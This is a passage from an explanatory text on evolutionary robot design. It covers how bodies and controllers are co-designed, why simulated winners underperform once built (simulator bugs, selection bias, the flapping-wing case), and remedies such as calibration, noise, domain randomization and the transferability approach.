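5. **Breed.** The program picks two survivors at random and makes a parent of the one in the better front, or of the less crowded one if they tie. It repeats this until it has enough parents, produces four offspring, and returns to step 1.

The method can preserve useless designs. A five-gram lump that never moves would be the lightest robot in the group, so no other robot could dominate it and it would survive every generation. Setting a minimum speed as a hard constraint removes it.

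### Why a new body needs its own controller

A controller fits a particular body, so a search may discard a promising new body if it tests that body with the old controller. If a neural network has eight outputs for eight motors, a ninth motor gets no signal. Even with the same motors, a longer leg swings more slowly and lands later, so the old timing may trip the robot.

The usual remedy is to put one search inside another. The outer search proposes a body, and the inner search trains a controller for it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and learns to favor those that earn reward. The body's score is how well it performs with the trained controller.

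Cutting the training short changes which bodies win. Song and colleagues describe a robot's performance after *C* rounds of training as *A* × tanh(*αC*/3000), where *A* is the highest level it can reach and *α* is how fast it learns. In an invented example, a robot with *A* = 6 and *α* = 4 leads one with *A* = 10 and *α* = 1.2 by 5.2 to 3.8 after 1,000 rounds, but trails it by 6.0 to 8.3 after 3,000. In simulations of 250 high-performing bodies, they found almost no relation between learning speed and the highest level reached (a rank correlation of 0.05), so early scores are a poor guide to which of the good bodies is best.

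One way to avoid favouring robots that merely learn quickly is to train the whole population for 500 rounds and make a provisional selection. If the selected robots learn over 10% faster than the population as a whole, which suggests a bias towards quick learners, the program trains every robot for another 100 rounds and selects again. This used 65% to 81% less training than giving every robot 3,000 rounds, with comparable results. All of these tests were in simulation.

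Sharing controllers between bodies also saves time. Sinha, Sontakke and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists*, tried this on a two-legged robot that hangs from helium balloons. Training a new controller for each of 200 bodies took 85 hours, and the best body crossed a simulated obstacle 57 cm high. Six shared controllers, each trained for a different region of the design space, cut the time to 27.7 hours, but the best body managed only 40 cm. With a single controller for all bodies, the best managed 35 cm. On ramps, however, the six shared controllers did as well as the individual ones. Sharing controllers can therefore reduce performance a lot or not at all, and the only way to tell is to train a few bodies individually and compare.

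### Ten million robots that learn

*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that made the inner loop fast enough to run for every body. The simulator is differentiable, so it calculates gradients as well as outcomes. The gradients show how a small change to each connection in the controller would affect the outcome, so the controller can improve in a few large steps instead of thousands of random attempts.

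The robots were flat lattices of up to 453 springs, some of which acted as muscles. Each generation had 10,000 parents and 10,000 offspring. The program gave each offspring a random controller, trained it for 35 steps and recorded the best score reached during training. It then deleted the worse half of the parents and offspring combined. A single run of 1,000 generations produced 10 million designs, while the largest earlier search that the team lists explored at most 600,000.

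Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, and later generations hardly moved before training. But they improved much more during training, so evolution had produced bodies that were easier to train. Runs on flat ground also produced tall "leaning towers" that fell over instead of walking, a familiar shortcut. Evolution could make these towers taller more easily than it could turn them into walkers.

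For the physical test, the team ran new searches limited to a smaller lattice and two muscles. They printed one winner as two parallel copies joined together, with metal springs that change length when heated. In simulation it moved 0.6 body lengths in five cycles, and the built robot moved 0.8. When the team replaced one muscle with a passive spring, the robot stopped travelling, and with 9 g of added weight it went backwards. This is good evidence that the evolved arrangement of muscles caused the movement. The test provides little evidence about the evolved controllers, because the real robot had no sensors and a person timed the heating to imitate the simulated gait. The robot was also far simpler than those in the main experiment.

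Strgar and Kriegman then trained a single controller for all bodies on more than 10 million random three-dimensional shapes before evolution began. New bodies could then be scored immediately, and 100 generations of 8,192 robots took 17 minutes. The shared controller also made recombination more useful. In the 2024 study, the two runs with recombination had done slightly worse than those without it. With the shared controller, recombined offspring were at first more likely to survive than mutated ones.

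Sharing a controller led to what Strgar and Kriegman call diversity collapse, in which the population filled with near-copies of the bodies the controller already handled well. When they reset the controller in every generation and briefly retrained it on the current population, diversity rose. They did not build any of these robots. *ECo-MoE*, from the same laboratory, also relies on a shared controller.

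### Evolution and its rivals

Xu and Hawkes built their 290 g wall-climbing robot to proportions found by a small evolutionary search, then played back the motion that the computer had calculated for it. The robot landed with both front and rear grippers in only 1 of 30 attempts. The evolved proportions worked, but the team had to adjust the motion by hand, giving up some speed. The robot then succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts and climbed a carpeted tube at almost two body lengths per second.

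Sinha and colleagues used a version of Bayesian optimization that picks each new candidate from regions where good designs have so far been common relative to poor ones. Their balloon robot had only four numbers to set. The built version of the optimized design crossed a 24 cm obstacle, compared with 8 cm for the original. Its legs were almost the same length as before, so the improvement came mainly from more lift and knee springs four times as stiff. A person steered both robots, so the comparison of their bodies was fair, but the learned controllers weren't tested.

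Gradient methods can adjust far more numbers at once. In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a neural network to predict how well a legged robot would perform, then followed the gradient of its predictions to adjust as many as 1,100 dimensions and other properties of the body. Without restrictions, the search often reached bodies that were predicted to perform excellently but did far worse in the simulator. Bohlinger and Peters therefore penalized designs that differed too much from a known robot. They tested their designs only in simulation, but the walking robot that Kriegman's laboratory designed with gradients in 2023, after exploring about ten designs, did work when built. Gradients are less useful for deciding whether to include a part, such as a battery, because they rely on changing a design gradually.

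Language models have knowledge of engineering that an evolutionary algorithm lacks. Nehme and colleagues asked four AI coding agents to use standard parts to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. Each agent could run 30 simulations per task, plus 30 more with a custom printed part if it failed. The agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks and 48% of the hardest. An evolutionary algorithm and a random search, each with 30 simulations, solved none, and with 300 they solved at most 20% of the easiest. When the team built the agents' designs that succeeded in simulation, 66% crossed the real obstacle within three attempts.

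This is strong evidence that language models need fewer simulations, but weaker evidence against evolution, because 30 trials is less than one generation in most of the searches in this section. The comparison also did not equalize total computation, including that used to run the language models, which matters if a simulation takes seconds and an engineer can run a million of them.

The two approaches also work together. In *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026), a language model edits the best bodies and keeps notes on what worked, while ordinary mutation continues. Notes from small grids helped on larger ones. On those larger grids, the combination's average score over repeated runs matched or beat that of a plain evolutionary algorithm on all seven simulated tasks.

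## Why the best simulated design often disappoints

A search selects designs by their simulated scores, but the design with the highest score is often not the best machine. Lipson and Pollack's pusher, for instance, came first in simulation but not once it was built. A quadruped that covered 1,294 mm in simulation covered 411 mm in reality. The size of the shortfall depends on what the simulator gets wrong and how many designs the search tries.

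### Missing physics and wrong numbers

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes several ways a simulator can get a machine's motion wrong. The simulator can leave out part of the physics, use wrong values for the physics it includes, or make errors in calculating the result.

Simulators have to leave things out, because a complete simulation would be too slow to run thousands of times. Most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They usually ignore the battery, whose voltage drops under load, weakening the motors. Contact is especially hard to simulate, because a real foot deforms as it lands and can stick, slip or bounce. The simulator may reduce all this to a few points and a simple friction rule.

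Nehme and colleagues built small robots from standard parts. Their first simulator, which used published data and estimates, passed 15 of the first designs, but none of them crossed its obstacle in reality, in 44 total tries. The simulator treated every joint as permanent, but real joints peeled apart, and the battery box fell off on a steep ramp. Gears that meshed perfectly in the simulator slipped in the real robots, so a motor whined while the wheels stood still.

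Some of the simulator's numbers were also wrong. It assumed that a friction pin could resist a twist of 24.5 N mm before turning, but when the team hung weights from a real pinned joint, the joint held only about 4.5 N mm. A design that relied on those pins to keep an arm stiff would have looked sound in every simulated trial.

A simple measurement can correct a wrong number in a simulator, but it can't make up for missing physics. The team also tilted a course board until a small car slid off it, which happened at 23° in one orientation and 15° in the other. The friction coefficient is the tangent of that angle, so it was about 0.42 in the first orientation and 0.27 in the second. A simulator with a single friction coefficient for the car must be wrong in at least one orientation, whatever that value is. An engineer who adjusts friction until one simulated robot matches a video of the real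 one may only be hiding a missing effect, and the adjusted value will then give the search wrong results for the next robot.

After an AI agent added the missing effects to the simulator and fitted its numbers to bench tests and videos, two thirds of the designs that passed in simulation crossed the real course. These were different designs from the first 15, and the agent corrected both kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't show which kind mattered more.

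### Energy from nowhere

Errors in the calculation itself produce the strangest winning designs. Lehman and colleagues collected several examples, including the swimmers that Karl Sims evolved in the same project as his falling towers. Some of these swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each one, so it always overshoots slightly on a curved path. The simplest case is a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, whose energy should never change. With Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (2π*f*Δ*t*)², where *f* is the number of bounces per second and Δ*t* is the length of the step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which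 is easy to overlook. One that bounces ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with. Fast twitching therefore gave creatures free energy, and selection favoured those that twitched. Sims's jumpers benefited from a separate error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to just a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with a strong upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, changed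 the rule for the time step and added damping at the floor.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control of an aircraft arrester, the cable and braking drums that stop a plane landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The cause was an error in the simulator. A force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer passing its highest reading, and the simulator treated zero force as no strain on the aircraft or pilot. As a result, controllers that braked hard enough to tear a real plane apart received the best scores.

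Correcting one such error may only uncover another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next search found a low-energy result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model was well tested, but presumably not on arrangements that no physicist would propose.

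### Choosing the best score also chooses the error

A simulator can mislead a search without any spectacular bug. Suppose every design's score is the sum of its true quality and the simulator's error for that design:

score = true quality + simulator error

Suppose also that the two are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the errors average zero. The simulator is then right on average for a design picked at random, but on average it overrates the winner, because a design can come first by being good, by having a large error in its favour, or by a bit of both.

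The spread of the scores is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 14.1 × 3.24 = 46 points above average. How much of that is real depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from quality:

expected true quality = score × (quality variance) / (quality variance + error variance)

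Here the variances are equal, so the fraction is a half. The winner's true quality is about 23 points above the mean, and the other 23 points of its score are error. The group usually contains a better design, since the highest true quality among 1,000 designs is on average about 32 points above the mean.

| Designs scored | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality in the group |
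|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 34 | 49 |

All figures are in points above the average design. In this example, a bigger search still finds a better machine, but the disappointment also grows, from 11 points to 34.

A less accurate simulator tends to give the winning design a higher score, even though the design itself is worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the best of 1,000 designs scores about 72 but is really only 14 or 15 above average. With a standard deviation of 5, it scores only 36 but is really 29 above average, so a record score is no reason to trust a simulator.

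Simulator bugs are more harmful than normally distributed errors because the errors they cause can be rare and very large. Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score. A person who tries ten designs has a 1% chance of finding such a design, while a search that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. That design will almost certainly get the highest score, although on average it is no better in reality than one picked at random.

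Evolution can produce a larger simulation error than picking once from a fixed group. The error depends on the design, so offspring inherit it and later mutations can enlarge it. For example, a creature that gains a little from twitching one small part can have descendants that gain more by twitching three.

Something similar happens when the simulator gives only a pass or a fail: the rarer good designs are, the smaller the share of passes that are correct. A simulator might pass every good design and, by mistake, 5% of the bad ones. If 200 designs in 1,000 are good, it passes those 200 and 40 bad ones, so 83% of its passes are correct. If the task is so hard that only 20 are good, it passes those 20 and 49 bad ones, so only 29% are correct. The robots of Nehme and colleagues fit this pattern: 77% of simulated passes held on the easiest real obstacles, 68% on the middle level and 42% on the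 hardest. Harder obstacles also put more strain on joints and gears, so the rarity of good designs probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Running the winner through the same simulator again does not expose the error, because a friction value that is too high is too high in every run. The design that scored 46 will score 46 again, and an engineer may mistake the agreement for confirmation. Repetition would help if the scores varied by chance from run to run. Averaging 100 runs would shrink a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to one of 1, and a lucky winner's average would fall close to its true score. Varying the starting position slightly catches designs that depend on an exact start, but it leaves the physics unchanged. Nehme and colleagues required each robot to pass from three slightly different starts, and a third of those that did still failed on the real course. Finding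 the error requires information from outside the simulator, or at least from a simulator with different errors. A second simulator whose errors were independent of the first's would, on average, give the winner in this example a score of 23.

### Thirteen flapping wings

Teams seldom build enough evolved designs to see how simulated performance relates to real performance. Rosser, Kok and colleagues could build enough for *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity* (2019) because each wing cost about a dollar in materials and took two hours to assemble.

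Their simulator treated a wing as a row of flat blades connected by springy joints, so that the wing could bend and twist. It calculated the air forces on each blade with a fast approximate formula, because simulating the airflow fully would have been too slow for a search. The formula left out wake capture, the force on a wing when it meets air that its previous stroke disturbed. The team used NSGA-II to look for wings with high lift, low drive power and low torque, while the flapping motion stayed fixed. One run's Pareto front contained more than 100 wings.

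The team built 13 evolved wings and three hand-designed ones. Each had a carbon-fibre spar, ribs attached by short steel wires that acted as springs, and a skin of metal-coated plastic film. A magnetic actuator swung one wing at a time back and forth five times a second while a laser sensor tracked its position. A force sensor under the actuator measured the lift, which the team averaged over five strokes. The table lists the evolved wings in order of predicted lift. Lift is given in grams, meaning the weight the force could hold up.

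| Wing | Span (mm) | Predicted lift (g) | Measured lift (g) | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 526 | 13.9 | 4.4 ± 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 64 |
| K | 517 | 13.1 | 3.2 ± 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| J | 454 | 13.0 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| H | 479 | 12.3 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| L | 509 | 10.1 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 5 | 13 | 64 |
| G | 393 | 8.0 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
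| E | 365 | 7.0 | 6.3 ± 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| I | 443 | 5.4 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| F | 383 | 5.2 | 6.2 ± 4.8 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| D | 341 | 4.6 | 6.0 ± 1.0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 352 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 0.4 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| A | 308 | 3.4 | 7.3 ± 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 100 |
| C | 308 | 2.9 | 10.1 ± 0.7 | 13 | 1 | 144 |

The wing with the highest predicted lift, 13.9 g, produced 4.4 g. The best real wing produced 10.1 g and had the lowest prediction of all, 2.9 g. The squared differences in rank add up to 600, so the rank correlation is

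ρ = 1 − 6 × 600 / (13 × (13² − 1)) = 1 − 3600/2184 = −0.65

The minus sign means that wings with higher predicted lift tended to produce less real lift. The measurement for wing F is very uncertain, but even if its real lift were at the bottom of its range, the correlation would still be about −0.5.

The selection effect alone can't explain a result this bad. In the worked example, scores and true quality have a correlation of +0.71, so the winner disappoints but still tends to be better than most. Here the correlation was negative, and the table suggests this was mostly because the simulator wrongly predicted more lift from long wings than from short ones. The seven wings shorter than 400 mm were predicted to produce 5.0 g of lift on average and produced 6.9 g. The six longer ones were predicted to produce 11.3 g and produced 3.1 g. Among the six long wings alone, the predicted order was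 fairly good, with a rank correlation of 0.66, although six wings are too few to rely on.

Rosser and colleagues believe that the best short wings gained from wake capture, the effect their simulator left out. For the long wings, they suggest that small errors in the individual blades compounded along the span. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither, for example by measuring the airflow. The predictions for most of the simpler wings were roughly right or too low, but beyond a certain complexity they became far too high. The team had expected the predictions to get steadily worse as wings became longer and had more blades.

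The search was still worth doing, because three evolved wings, A, C and G, beat the best hand-designed wing, which produced 6.4 g. But a team that built only the wing predicted to perform best would have concluded that evolution did worse than a human designer.

The correlation of −0.65 describes these 13 wings and may not be typical of flapping wings, let alone of evolved machines. The team chose the wings to cover a wide range of complexity and predicted lift, which can make a correlation stronger than it would be in a random sample. They tested at only one flapping frequency and with one fixed motion, and a long wing that performs badly at five strokes a second might do better at three. The search also rewarded low power and torque, so some of the wings with low predicted lift were on the front because they were efficient.

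### Where simulation predicts well

Antenna engineers have much less trouble with this problem. When Lohn and colleagues tested NASA's first evolved antenna for Space Technology 5, it met its gain requirements. *AAFIYA* (2026), which presents a method for measuring antennas, even uses close agreement with simulation as evidence that the measurements are sound.

One reason is that physicists have known the equations for radio waves since the nineteenth century, and simulating an antenna doesn't require modeling how feet slip. Thin wires are particularly easy to simulate. *Giant Rotational Meta-Doppler from Genetically Designed Superscatterers* (2026) explains the standard method, which it uses inside an evolutionary search. Since current flows only along a thin wire, the program can divide the wire into short segments and solve for the current in each one, instead of calculating the field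 throughout the surrounding space. The result is a matrix equation that a computer can solve quickly. This makes the simulator both fast and accurate, whereas Rosser's team had to give up accuracy for speed.

Manufacturing errors can also make a built design perform worse than its simulation. *Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026) reports small differences between simulated and measured antennas and attributes them to manufacturing tolerances. The differences pushed two of the designs slightly over the limit on reflected signal. A search tends to stop just inside a limit, so even a small error can push the built machine past it.

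A search can also produce an antenna design in which small errors matter a great deal. In *Genetically Synthesized Supergain Broadband Wire-Bundle Antenna*, Uziel, Vovchuk and colleagues (2023) evolved the lengths and positions of copper wires in a bundle, aiming for an unusually strong beam from a very small antenna. Such antennas depend on several resonances reinforcing one another, which makes them sensitive to tiny changes in shape and to losses in the material. The team cut the wires to within 0.03 mm and pushed them into a block of foam.

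The antenna's directivity, which describes how narrowly it concentrates its signal, was 9.15 dBi against a prediction of 9.01. However, the measured figure combines two planes, and directivity was half a decibel better than predicted in one and nearly two decibels worse in the other. The gain, which also counts the power lost on the way, was 6.15 dBi instead of 8.81, so the antenna sends out a little over half the predicted power in its best direction. Uziel and colleagues think the directivity was slightly higher because the simulation left out the cable that feeds the antenna, but they don't explain the missing gain. The evolved shape did work, and the error was far smaller than for the long flapping wings, though still large enough to matter to anyone who needed 8 dBi.

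### How well simulators rank robots

The order of the scores matters more than their exact values when choosing a design. If a simulator doubles every robot's speed, it is inaccurate, but the fastest robot still scores highest. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the correlation between simulated and real performance across several robots or controllers. Without a good correlation, they argue, a change that improves performance in simulation could have any effect in reality, so the engineer has to test every change on the physical robot.

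Recent measurements mostly find a positive but imperfect relation between performance in simulation and performance on real robots. They compare different learned controllers on existing robots, which is easier than comparing new bodies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared five controllers' results in a widely used simulator with their published results on real robots, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator ranked eight of the ten possible pairs of controllers correctly. That is good enough to discard a poor controller but not to choose confidently between the best two.

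*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports simulated and real results for nine controllers on a common set of benchmarks. The rank correlation between simulation and reality is 0.58 for success rate and only 0.18 for furthest progress towards the goal. One controller, InternVLA-A1, ranked second in reality but tied for second-last in simulation. These figures are rough because eight of the nine controllers succeeded in under 5% of real trials, so a handful of successes decided their order. The simulated benchmark also emphasizes memory and long tasks more, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests rather than faults in the simulator.

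Engineers can calibrate a simulator for a robot they already have, but a search over bodies keeps proposing robots that nobody has measured. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a paper on designing humanoid robots, warns that a more detailed or realistic simulator does not by itself guarantee correct behaviour when the body changes. It calls for motor and contact models calibrated against real parts, and for checks on whether a design's success depends on a quirk of the simulator.

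But the simulator does not have to be accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research on robot control in which a model that was accurate mainly around high-scoring behaviour led to better results than one that was equally accurate everywhere. This suggests that engineers who evolve designs should work mainly on simulating the designs the search favours accurately. Errors in simulating robots that fall over immediately do little harm, because selection removes those robots anyway. Rosser's team would have gained most from measuring a few long wings early in the search.

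## Making designs that still work when built

An engineer can correct the simulator, look for designs that work despite its errors, or test candidates on real hardware during the search. Correcting the simulator usually takes the fewest real trials, and evolving directly on hardware takes the most. Many projects combine several methods.

### Correcting the simulator

An engineer can find out which physics a simulator is missing by building a few different machines and comparing each with its simulation. If no choice of parameter values makes the two agree, the simulator needs to model another effect. This happened with the small car of Nehme and colleagues, whose friction depended on its orientation.

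Each physical effect added to the simulator takes time to program and usually slows down every trial. If trials take ten times as long, a 17-hour search takes about a week. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, note that simulating a fluid can be slower than running the real machine, which removes the main reason for simulating it. Even with the added effect, the search may produce a design that works only because the simulator omits something else.

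Changing the machine is sometimes easier than changing the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend motors that respond quickly and consistently, and bodies that are stable or flexible enough to tolerate small errors. They also suggest limiting speed at first, because slow movements depend less on exact forces and delays, but this doesn't suit robots that need to run or jump.

Wrong numbers are cheaper to fix than missing physics. Engineers call the process system identification:

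1. Weigh the parts, and measure friction, stiffness and motor delay on a bench.
2. Send the real machine a fixed series of commands and record how it moves.
3. Send the simulated machine the same commands and compare the two movements.
4. Adjust the uncertain numbers until the movements agree, then check the result against a recording that played no part in the fitting.

A common measure for step 3 is the replay error, the average squared distance between the simulated and real positions. If a robot is at 10, 19 and 27 cm at three moments when its simulation is at 10, 20 and 30 cm, the error is (0 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.3 cm².

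In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey calibrated a simulator this way for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They wrote equations for its wheels, infrared sensors and light sensors, and fitted the constants to measurements of the real robot. They included the distance from each sensor to the nearest object but left out the object's height, which they judged unimportant. They warned that many other robots are probably far harder to simulate accurately.

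When no simulator settings reproduce the real machine's movements, a neural network can learn a correction from the difference between simulated and real movements. Aljalbout and colleagues cite networks that correct the simulated air forces on a fast drone and the simulated bending of a soft pneumatic arm. Training such a network requires recordings from the real machine, and the correction is reliable only for movements similar to those recorded, which limits its use in a search over new body designs.

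### Hiding the simulator's errors with noise

A simulator can be wrong about many things as long as the winning design does not depend on them. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) turns this idea into a method for evolving controllers. The engineer first lists the few interactions the task requires, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall, and models them reasonably well. The simulator also has to contain features with no sound basis in reality, and the program changes these so much at random from trial to trial that no controller can score reliably by using them. It also varies the well-modelled interactions slightly, so controllers have to tolerate small errors in them.

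Suppose a simulator models an infrared sensor well at close range but returns exactly zero when the wall is far away. A controller could evolve to treat zero as a sign that the robot is in the middle of the room. A real sensor never returns exactly zero, so the real robot would get lost. If the simulator replaces the zero with a different random reading in each trial, the controller can't use this signal and must evolve another way to navigate.

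Jakobi tested the method with very simple simulators. One set of controllers performed a memory task on a Khepera robot, and another steered a camera-guided robot toward a triangle instead of a square under very noisy conditions. Controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots. Jakobi counted a controller as successful if the robot did its job, even if it moved differently than in the simulation. That is the right standard for most engineering, but meeting it doesn't show that the simulator predicted the robot's movements.

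The difficult part is deciding what to randomize and by how much. Jakobi and colleagues earlier compared simulators with no noise, the noise they measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They tested each level on two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. The measured noise gave very good agreement between simulation and reality, although the team judged this by eye and ran only five searches per noise level on each task.

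Simulating more noise than the real robot experiences may help evolution. At the first European conference on evolutionary robotics, Anil Seth reported that high noise helped a simulated Khepera robot evolve more complex behaviour for finding its way home, and that noise could speed up evolution. The noise may have kept the population from settling on a simple trick. These results came from simulation, so they don't show that the extra noise improved transfer to a real robot.

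Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general rule for choosing the noise, so an engineer may need many experiments to get it right. They think choosing the noise is especially hard for legged robots. One reason is that foot contact is the hardest thing to simulate, and a walking robot depends on it most, so an engineer can't hide it from the controller as they could a false sensor reading.

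### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies much the same idea to physical quantities. Between trials, the program varies properties such as mass, friction and delay, so a design has to work across a range of values. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with some of robotics' most impressive results, including four-legged walking and drones that raced at champion level. In those projects, the body was fixed and only the controller was trained.

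The engineer gives each uncertain quantity a range, preferably based on measurements, and scores every candidate on several random draws from those ranges. It is best to use the same draws for every candidate in a generation, so that none wins by getting an easier floor, and to make new draws for the next generation. With 20 draws per candidate, the search takes 20 times as long as with one.

The table shows how randomization changes which robot wins. It gives the distance in centimetres that each of three invented robots walks on floors with different friction coefficients.

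| Robot | Friction 0.05 | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 0 | 20 | 120 | 30 |
| Trotter | 5 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Shuffler | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.5, the sprinter wins. If the program averages the results over coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the trotter wins with 75 cm to the sprinter's 57 cm. Choosing the trotter means giving up a third of the best simulated performance, which is worthwhile if the real coefficient could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but not if a measurement has already shown that it is 0.5. Spending money on measurement can therefore recover some of the lost performance.

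Too wide a range can exclude every useful design. Suppose an engineer adds a friction coefficient of 0.05, which is as slippery as ice, and scores each robot by its worst result. The shuffler now ranks first, although the robot will never walk on ice and the trotter is about three times as fast on every realistic floor. The trotter would still rank first on average score, because one extreme condition affects an average less. But a robot can have a good average and still fail every time in one condition.

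To avoid starting with an impossible problem, designers can begin with a narrow range and widen it as the controller succeeds, or use recordings from the real robot to choose the range. Aljalbout and colleagues describe both methods.

Some controllers learn to estimate the current conditions and adjust their movements to suit. A body usually can't adjust, so it has to work acceptably across the whole range of conditions. For example, a leg that is too long for a slippery floor stays too long. If the program trains each body's controller under one fixed set of conditions, the search may choose a body that works only under those conditions.

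Randomization cannot add physics that the simulator lacks. A robot may pass simulated tests at 100 friction values and then fall apart once built, because joints in the simulator cannot break. The method also works poorly if the range is centred on the wrong value, or if the program varies related quantities independently. For example, a heavier limb is usually harder to swing, so varying its weight and its resistance to rotation separately can produce limbs that could not exist.

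### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The transferability approach of Mouret, Koos and Doncieux uses a few real trials to learn which designs the simulator predicts accurately. The program then searches for designs that perform well in simulation and that the simulator probably predicts accurately.

They developed it on a four-legged robot with eight motors, changing the gait but not the body. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Each motor swung back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait. One set the angle around which the motors swung, and the other set the size of the swing, both up to 75°.

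The team first evolved gaits in simulation alone. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have transferred far better than others. The simulator predicted foot slip poorly, and gaits that kept the robot off balance made small errors grow.

Because each gait was just two numbers, the team could map nearly all the possibilities. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 more on the real robot, then estimated the points in between. The real trials took more than 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak. Gaits in one corner of the map looked excellent in simulation but were very bad on the real robot.

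The two maps overlapped in part of one peak, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as good as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a useful gait, but nothing kept a search based only on simulated distance in the region where the simulator was accurate.

#### How the search works

A transferability function takes a description of a design and gives a score for how well the simulation matches reality. The engineer has to choose how to measure that match. The team compared the robot's whole path in three dimensions. Total distance is easy to compare, but two gaits can cover the same distance by different routes.

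Testing every gait would defeat the purpose, so the program estimates this function from about ten real trials:

1. It simulates a population of 40 gaits and records three features of each: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre, and the direction the robot faces at the end.
2. Every 20 generations, the team runs one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. They measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
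3. The program estimates the departure for every other gait from those already tested, giving more weight to tested gaits with similar features.
4. The NSGA-II algorithm selects gaits for both simulated distance and predicted agreement with reality.
5. After 200 generations, the program discards gaits whose predicted agreement is below a threshold set by the user, and returns the one with the greatest simulated distance.

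The estimate in step 3 uses inverse distance weighting. In a common version of this method, each tested gait gets a weight of 1/*d*², where *d* measures how much its features differ from those of the new gait. Suppose one tested gait has an error of 10 and lies at *d* = 1, and another has an error of 100 and lies at *d* = 3. Their weights are 1 and 1/9, so the predicted error is

(10 × 1 + 100 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 19

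The new gait is much more like the accurate one, so the program expects it to transfer fairly well.

Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where the simulator fails is easier than learning the real distance directly from the same ten trials. To learn the distance, the program would have to learn the physics of a walking robot from a handful of examples. Learning where the simulator fails may require only a simple rule. For instance, if a simulated robot bounces impossibly high when it hits the ground, its height alone shows that the result is wrong.

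#### How it compared

The team ran each method at least ten times.

| Method | Testing on the real robot | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Transferability approach | about 10 trials | best of all, and close to the simulated distance |
| Evolution in simulation only | none until the end | far below the simulated distance |
| Simulation, then small adjustments on the robot | 10 steps of adjustment | better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
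| Learning to predict the real distance | about 10 trials | better than simulation only, but not significantly better than evolving on the robot |
| Evolution on the robot only | 20 trials | worse than the transferability approach |

The approach beat evolution on the real robot while using about half as many real trials, which is strong evidence for it on this problem. Adjusting the winning gait from simulation afterwards did not help enough, perhaps because small changes can't turn a gait that scores well only in simulation into one that works well on the real robot. The team got similar results in a second experiment, in which a robot had to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

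However, the transferability approach found gaits that were good both in simulation and on the robot, but not the best in either, where the best possible distance was about 1,500 mm. A stricter threshold in step 5 gives a gait that is less likely to fail but probably slower.

The problem was also easy, with only two numbers to choose and many good solutions. Ten trials would cover much less of a search with 50 numbers. The prediction can also be wrong. Selection will then favour gaits whose reliability the prediction overestimates, so the program keeps testing during the search. If the simulator is inaccurate for every good design, the method can't find one.

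### Evolving on real hardware

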